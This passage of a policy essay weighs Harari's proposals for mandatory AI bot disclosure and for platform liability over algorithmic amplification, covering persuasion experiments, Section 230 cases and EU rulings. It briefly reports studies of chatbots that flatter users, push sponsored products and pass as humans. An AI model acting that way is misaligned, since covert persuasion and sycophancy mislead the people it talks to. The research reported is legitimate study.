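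*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested conversation instead. Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points among people who talked to an unlabeled chatbot, and by 13.1 among those who saw both a notice that it was an AI and the EU's label for AI-generated content. Almost everyone remembered the label afterward. A basic notice did no better in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 people on chatbots that flatter their users. Many people who open a chat window probably assume they are talking to software, and so learn nothing new from a notice. That makes these results slightly weaker evidence against Harari's proposal than they seem, since he is concerned with people who think they are talking to a human.

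Labels may work less well in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2 percent of people chose a sponsored product when a chatbot had instructions to promote it, compared with 22.4 percent when they used an ordinary search page. The researchers concluded that labels like those in existing online shops do not seem to be enough to make people notice the persuasion.

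A disclosure rule will therefore probably not make propaganda much less persuasive to those who read it. Harari's first reason still holds, because a citizen who knows she is arguing with a bot can decide that it isn't worth her time, however good its arguments are. His concern about numbers also still holds, because a thousand labeled bots do not look like a thousand citizens, and none of these experiments tested that effect. People also seem to want the information. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants strongly preferred comments from humans to comments from AI, but liked comments of undisclosed origin least.

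Lawmakers who want to weaken propaganda should require bots to disclose more than their identity. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade does reduce its effect. A notice could say that the bot is an AI instructed to win votes for a particular candidate. Teaching people about AI may also help, judging by *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). Disclosure need not make the bots that Harari welcomes less useful. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) found that a bot brought more arguments into a discussion even when people knew it was an AI.

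### Disclosure laws and their critics

Some governments have already adopted rules of this kind. California has a law on bots, SB 1001, and another on companion chatbots, SB 243. According to Mei, measures in states such as California and New York include bans on deceptive chatbot interactions. According to Gallegos and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires those who deploy AI-generated or manipulated content to label it. Members of Congress introduced two bills with similar aims in 2023.

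Harari's rule is narrower than a duty to label AI-generated content, which makes it easier to defend against several objections. If a councillor reads out a speech that a chatbot drafted, the text is AI-generated, but a real person is delivering it, and Harari has no complaint. He objects when there is no person behind the words to argue with.

American critics may say that a disclosure rule is compelled speech, meaning that the government forces someone to express a message. Mei thinks many duties on platforms are open to this challenge, and cites *Wooley v. Maynard*, the 1977 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against forcing people to display a state motto. Volokh and colleagues point to precedents on the other side. In *Citizens United*, eight of the nine justices accepted disclosure requirements for corporate political speech, and the Court has also allowed some for advertising. Unlike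 a motto, which expresses a belief, a short notice such as "this account is automated" states a fact that listeners can use, so it has a fair chance of surviving in court. A duty on platforms to find and remove every bot that poses as a person would be more vulnerable, because it would interfere with their decisions about what to publish.

The philosophers Chomanski and Lauwaert worry more about who would enforce the rule. As Brown recounts, they argue that the law should never require labels on AI-generated political content. If labels make people believe a message less, officials have a reason to look for signs of AI in messages they dislike and ignore them in messages that suit them. The experiments weaken this objection somewhat, since officials gain little from a label that barely reduces belief. Removing accounts would suppress messages much more effectively. The penalty Harari proposed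 in Geneva therefore makes the danger Chomanski and Lauwaert describe considerably worse. A government that could threaten executives with 20 years in prison over suspected bots would not need to prove much, because a frightened company would delete any account that officials complained about.

Companies would also need a way to tell bots from people, and the style of a comment is not a reliable sign. Some participants in *Label Over Logic?* suspected that comments labeled as human came from an AI because they were too polished, while others took typos and emotion in comments labeled as AI for signs of a human author. Companies could instead make everyone prove that they are human. In his report from Geneva, Mollman mentioned Worldcoin, a startup cofounded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which offers such proof with an iris scan. In principle, people could prove that they are human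 without giving their names, and so stay anonymous to other users. But someone who posts about an abusive employer would have to trust the company doing the checking never to connect the post to them. A milder rule would require bots to declare themselves and have platforms investigate only suspicious accounts. It would miss more bots, but that seems acceptable if it lets people speak without registering first.

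Foreign operators are the least likely to obey the ban. A propaganda office abroad will not label its bots, and its staff need not fear an American or European prison. Governments also cannot rely on the big AI companies to stop such operators by refusing them as customers. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave extra training to a small model that anyone can download, and it became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. The best argument for Harari's decision to hold platforms responsible is that the law can reach them when it cannot reach the operator. Fining platforms that neglect reasonable precautions would hold them responsible without the risks of prison.

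Personal agents make the rule hard to interpret. Suppose a woman tells her AI agent to oppose a parking plan on her town's online forum, and the agent posts under her name. Volokh and colleagues would see a person using a tool to speak. Sarah Fisher, who wants platforms to label AI-generated text, accepts that the text becomes the user's own speech when the user adopts it, for example by pasting it into a post. Brown asks what counts as adopting. Agents make his question more pressing because the woman may never read what her agent writes.

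Harari's complaint that arguing with bots wastes people's time suggests when an AI agent should disclose what it is. If someone approves each post her agent writes and reads the replies, her neighbors are arguing with a person who can change her mind, and the agent does little more than secretarial work. If the agent argues while she sleeps, her neighbors are wasting their time in the way Harari describes, and the agent should tell them that it is software acting for her.

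## Making companies liable for what their algorithms promote

Harari's second policy concerns posts that real people write. Suppose a man invents a story that a local restaurant poisoned its customers, and Facebook's recommendation algorithm shows it to half the county. Harari would hold Facebook responsible for promoting the story, but he would not ask it to censor the man, even though he is lying.

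He defended this to Sorkin by comparing the platform to a newspaper. If the chief editor of the New York Times put a hate-filled conspiracy theory at the top of the front page, nobody would accept the excuse that someone else had written it. In The Singju Post's transcript, he adds the example of the church councils at Hippo and Carthage, which decided in the late fourth century what the New Testament would include. They included the First Epistle to Timothy, which tells women to be silent, and left out the Acts of Paul and Thecla, in which a woman preaches and works miracles. The bishops wrote neither text, but Harari thinks their choice shaped what billions of Christians believed about women.

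The comparison shows that choosing what people see is a form of power, but it is less helpful on what the law should do about that power. A newspaper is liable for libel anywhere in its pages, while Harari wants Facebook to be liable only for what it promotes. An American newspaper that ran a hateful conspiracy theory about an ethnic minority would usually not be liable, because the First Amendment protects most hateful speech and libel law mainly protects identifiable people and businesses. In his example, Harari is therefore asking for more than American law requires of editors.

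### Myanmar and the evidence on feeds

Harari's main example is Myanmar, where in 2016 and 2017 a campaign of ethnic cleansing killed thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and drove hundreds of thousands from the country. He told Sorkin that people there were posting cooking lessons and sermons on compassion as well as stories about Rohingya terrorists. Facebook had set its algorithms to increase engagement, and they promoted the stories about terrorists.

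Outside investigators support much of this. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hate in Myanmar, where most users thought of Facebook as the internet. But the mission called for further examination of how far the posts had led to violence. Amnesty International went further in 2022, concluding that Facebook's algorithms had proactively amplified hatred of the Rohingya.

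Facebook admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. That is mostly an admission that it removed too little, and Harari is reluctant to ask companies to remove what people write. When Facebook acted that August, it banned the commander-in-chief of Myanmar's army. Changing the algorithm would have reduced the army's audience but not taken down its pages.

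Experiments suggest that Harari is right about what engagement ranking promotes. Smitha Milli and colleagues reported in 2025 that Twitter's algorithm showed users more angry and hostile political posts than a chronological feed did, and that users did not prefer the political posts it chose. Even Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026), which opposes the kind of liability Harari proposes, accepts that algorithms built purely for engagement can promote emotional political content that people don't want.

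The effects on attitudes are smaller and less consistent. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reranked the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. People who saw less partisan hostility felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. In a 2026 study by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, nearly 5,000 American X users spent seven weeks with either an algorithmic or a chronological feed. Switching the algorithm on moved some political opinions to the right, but switching it off had no comparable effect, and neither change affected hostility between the parties. In an earlier experiment, during the 2020 election, Facebook and Instagram users had chronological feeds for three months. The change had no significant effect on polarization, but those users saw more material from untrustworthy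 sources.

A two-point change is small for one person, though it could matter across a whole electorate. None of these studies covered a country whose army was preparing to expel a minority, and findings about Americans with many other sources of news are a poor guide to what Facebook did in Myanmar.

### Section 230

An American suing on Harari's theory would first face Section 230, the 1996 law that says no online service shall be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provides. The Fourth Circuit's *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025) explains the law's origin. New York's courts held publishers responsible for a libel they printed, but distributors only if they knew about it. In 1995 one of those courts classed Prodigy, an online service, as a publisher because it screened and edited its message boards. Prodigy had therefore increased its legal risk by trying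 to keep its boards clean, and Congress passed Section 230 in response.

The plaintiff in that case, known as M.P., made almost exactly Harari's argument. She was present in 2015 when Dylann Roof murdered her father, the Reverend Clementa Pinckney, and eight other people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. She called Facebook's algorithm a defective product and alleged that the company had designed it to maximize engagement, that extremist posts produce the most engagement, and that the algorithm had therefore shown Roof white supremacist material.

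The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Facebook. Goldman's *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)* highlights the majority's reasoning that the plaintiff could not show the algorithm was dangerous without showing that it favored one type of content over another. Her claim therefore treated Facebook as a publisher. The judges added that she would have lost even without Section 230, because she had not plausibly alleged a close enough causal link between Facebook's conduct and the murders under South Carolina law. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* (2025).

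Another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, had reached the opposite conclusion in August 2024 in *Anderson v. TikTok*. The case concerned Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who died after TikTok recommended a video of a "blackout challenge," in which people choke themselves until they faint. Judge Patty Shwartz wrote that by choosing what to promote to particular users, TikTok "is engaged in its own first-party speech." Section 230 covers only information from others, so the court held that it did not protect TikTok's recommendation.

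Shwartz relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court said that platforms make "expressive choices" when they use their guidelines to decide what to display in feeds and in what order. This makes suing harder, because the company may have a defense either way. Section 230 protects the company if a recommendation is only the user's speech, and the First Amendment may protect it if the recommendation is the company's own speech. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* describes the two protections as inversely related.

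The First Amendment protects Facebook less than Section 230 does. It allows people to sue newspapers for libel, so without Section 230 the restaurant owner would have a real chance against Facebook. But removing Section 230 would probably do very little for someone who sued over a hateful theory about a whole ethnic group.

*Moody* may also protect companies less than they hope. Brown notes that the Court declined to decide whether platforms speak through their recommendation algorithms, and three justices regarded its discussion of feeds as nonbinding, according to *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice*. West, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi argue that moderation conveys a platform's values but that a recommendation algorithm only predicts what will hold people's attention. Brown answers with an imaginary local editor who tells his staff to print whatever readers find engaging,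 because people who work from nine to five deserve a good time. That editor is expressing a view about what a newspaper is for, and Brown thinks a platform might be doing the same.

Brown's editor at least knows what his policy puts in the paper. If the algorithm discovered by itself that hatred was useful, as Harari says, the company can't easily claim that it was expressing anything by promoting it. So Harari's belief that algorithms act as agents would help his case in court. Ball's correction, that managers made the important choices, would help Facebook claim free speech protection.

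### Suing over design

American plaintiffs have recently had more success by focusing their complaints on how a platform works and avoiding particular posts. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, who attributed her worsening mental health to a childhood addiction to social media. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Her lawyers avoided Section 230 by focusing on features such as autoplay. Both companies appealed in July. Meta had already told the trial judge that other people's content had addicted her, which would bring the case back under Section 230, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

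Nevada is suing Meta on a similar theory, and its supreme court has let the case proceed. In August 2026 Meta asked the US Supreme Court to review that decision. Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) uses Harari's newspaper comparison to argue against liability. Meta's lawyers write that deciding which stories "deserve the front page" is a core editorial judgment that the First Amendment protects. They object that Nevada's judges denied Meta's decisions protection under Section 230 because the decisions are Meta's own, and under the First Amendment because they are not expressive enough. The lawyers write that these two conclusions "both cannot be right."

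But both could be right about autoplay. Meta, not a user, starts the next video, and doing so conveys no obvious opinion. The argument is harder to make about a feed that ranks one political post above another, which is the case Harari cares about. A jury's finding that a feed is too hard to stop using also doesn't settle whether the company should be liable for promoting a lie.

### The European version

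European judges have come closer to Harari's rule. EU law exempts hosting services from liability for users' illegal content if they don't know about it, or remove it quickly once they do. In June 2026 the EU's highest court considered a case about Coyote, a French driving app whose users warn one another about roadside checks. The Court of Justice of the EU's summary of the ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Joined Cases C-188/24* (2026), says a company loses the exemption if its algorithm determines how, under what conditions and in what order of priority users' information appears, because the company then controls that information. The lawyer Wesley Horion, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Online platforms responsible for content selected by algorithms*, says the same unlawful post could now lead to different outcomes depending on whether a platform "neutrally hosted" or promoted it.

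A regional court in Frankfurt applied the ruling to Meta on 16 September. Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca (2026) describe the case in *Meta, Scam Ads and the Shrinking Scope of the Hosting Exemption*. Scammers had used the name of Finanzfluss, a German financial education company, and the face of its cofounder Thomas Kehl to lure Facebook and Instagram users into fraudulent investments. Finanzfluss reported more than 250 fake profiles and ads in one month and needed one employee to look for them full-time. Meta took them down, sometimes after weeks, and new ones appeared almost daily. Meta argued that it was a neutral host, but the court ruled against it.

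In *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*, Johnson (2026) objects that the decision sets platforms an unrealistic standard and ignores the root of the problem, and would rather the authorities pursued the fraudsters. In *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability*, Schmon (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the judges announced a general test in a case about navigation, not social media. Some of the test's limits are also unclear. According to Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*, a company can use basic recommendation and indexing and keep the exemption, which it loses only if its algorithm goes further in the company's own interest.

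The European rule still differs from Harari's in two ways. A company that loses the exemption is liable only if the post itself broke the law, so it can put a lawful lie at the top of the feed without being liable. But the judges' test depends on control over the order of posts, which an algorithm exercises even when it puts a post last, so a platform might be liable for an illegal post that it showed to almost nobody.

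### Two posts and a cautious company

Harari says his policy leaves human speech alone. To test this, suppose a platform is deciding whether to promote each of two posts. One is the false story about the restaurant, and the other is a nurse's true report that her hospital hid an outbreak of infections. Assume the platform knows which is true. The figures below are invented, but the legal costs roughly follow Techdirt, which estimates that a company can end a lawsuit for $50,000 to $100,000 with Section 230, and for perhaps $5 million to $10 million if it has to rely on the First Amendment.

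| Invented figures | False post about the restaurant | True post about the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Extra advertising income from promoting it | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Chance of a lawsuit | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cost of a lawsuit with Section 230 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected legal cost with Section 230 | $100 | $100 |
| Cost of a lawsuit without Section 230 | $9 million, including damages | $6 million, all for the defense |
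| Expected legal cost without Section 230 | $9,000 | $6,000 |

With Section 230, the company promotes both posts and the restaurant suffers. Without it, the company demotes both, because each would cost more in expected legal bills than it earns. The nurse loses her audience even though her post is true and the company would have won a lawsuit over it.

The result depends heavily on what it costs to win. The company will promote the nurse's post if a successful defense costs less than $2 million. If judges could dismiss the hospital's lawsuit early, so that the company spent $500,000 on its defense, the expected cost would be $500, and the company would promote her post while still demoting the lie. A liability law without a cheap way to end bad lawsuits would therefore harm honest speakers a good deal.

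Harari could reply that the nurse remains free to post, but Brown points out that people mostly speak in order to be heard, and hiding a post from every feed can defeat that purpose as thoroughly as deleting it. He concludes that demotion, like removal, needs a justification. Brown doesn't think everyone is owed a large audience, and he finds it harder to blame a platform whose algorithm simply predicts that few people will be interested. But in the example, the platform expected many people to be interested in the nurse's post and hid it because it feared the hospital's lawyers.

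Supporters of liability have a fair answer to part of this objection. In *Sunset and Renew*, Stanger, Tang and Lanier (2024) argue that Congress should let Section 230 expire and replace it with a law that protects what people say but not "algorithmic virality." On their view, users have a right to speak but no right to a company's help in going viral. Most users get little such help now. Brown cites an estimate that the top 1 percent of authors on Twitter receive 80 percent of the views.

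A platform could also stop choosing what its users see. The Frankfurt court named Mastodon and Bluesky as networks that might keep the exemption. In *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological*, Hof (2026) thinks the judges got Bluesky's feeds wrong but their reasoning about user control could be useful. Techdirt responds that the vast majority of people prefer algorithmic feeds. It also warns that Google and Meta could afford the lawsuits, while smaller rivals would have to either shut down or block anything risky.

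The supporters' answer rebuts a claim that the nurse is owed an audience, but it doesn't address the bias that liability would introduce. Hospitals, companies and politicians can afford to sue, so their critics' posts would be the riskiest to promote.

Members of Congress have proposed several versions of the idea. Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly announced an Algorithm Accountability Act that would remove Section 230's protection from companies whose algorithms amplify harmful content, and let individuals sue them. Malter (2026) reported in *Rep. Jim McGovern Introduces Big Tech Accountability Act* that Representative Jim McGovern introduced a bill in September 2026 to hold technology companies accountable for amplifying dangerous disinformation and violence. The bills that have advanced furthest protect only children. Birnbaum (2026) reported in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules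 Advance in US Senate* that a Senate committee unanimously approved a package in August that includes a duty to "exercise reasonable care," but that the House had passed a version without that duty in June.

Senator Chris Murphy's bill would instead tax large platforms that use personal data to promote content, at rates from 10 to 50 percent, according to MediaPost's *Bill Would Tax Platforms That Make Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026). The tax would not help the restaurant, but it would also give the company no special reason to bury the nurse's post.

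### Harm, fault and causation

Harari does not say which harms a company should be liable for. The law treats a false accusation against a restaurant, a child's death and an ethnic cleansing campaign very differently. His usual example, the hate-filled conspiracy theory, is often lawful. To make companies liable for promoting it, a legislature would have to define which theories are forbidden, and would come close to creating the truth police he opposes. Limiting liability to posts that are already illegal, as European law does, would avoid this problem, but companies could then promote many of the lies that worry him without being liable.

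He is also vague about fault. He told Sorkin that Facebook's algorithms "deliberately" spread hate, but also that nobody at Facebook wanted an ethnic cleansing campaign. A court could hold the company responsible anyway, as courts often hold employers responsible for what their employees do at work, or it could require proof that managers knew of the danger and carried on. Techdirt cites *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which a publisher was not held liable for a mushroom encyclopedia that led readers to eat poisonous mushrooms, because publishers have no duty to check everything they print. Requiring proof of knowledge would be consistent with that ruling and would still make a company liable if it ignored repeated warnings. It would also protect the nurse better than strict liability, though that protection might end once the hospital told the platform she was lying.

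Causation may be the hardest thing to prove. The Los Angeles jury found that two companies' designs had been a substantial factor in one woman's illness. M.P. could not establish a similar link to Roof's radicalization, which, by her own account, began with a Google search. In a case about Myanmar, a court would have to decide how much less violence there would have been if Facebook had shown people cooking lessons instead of hateful posts.
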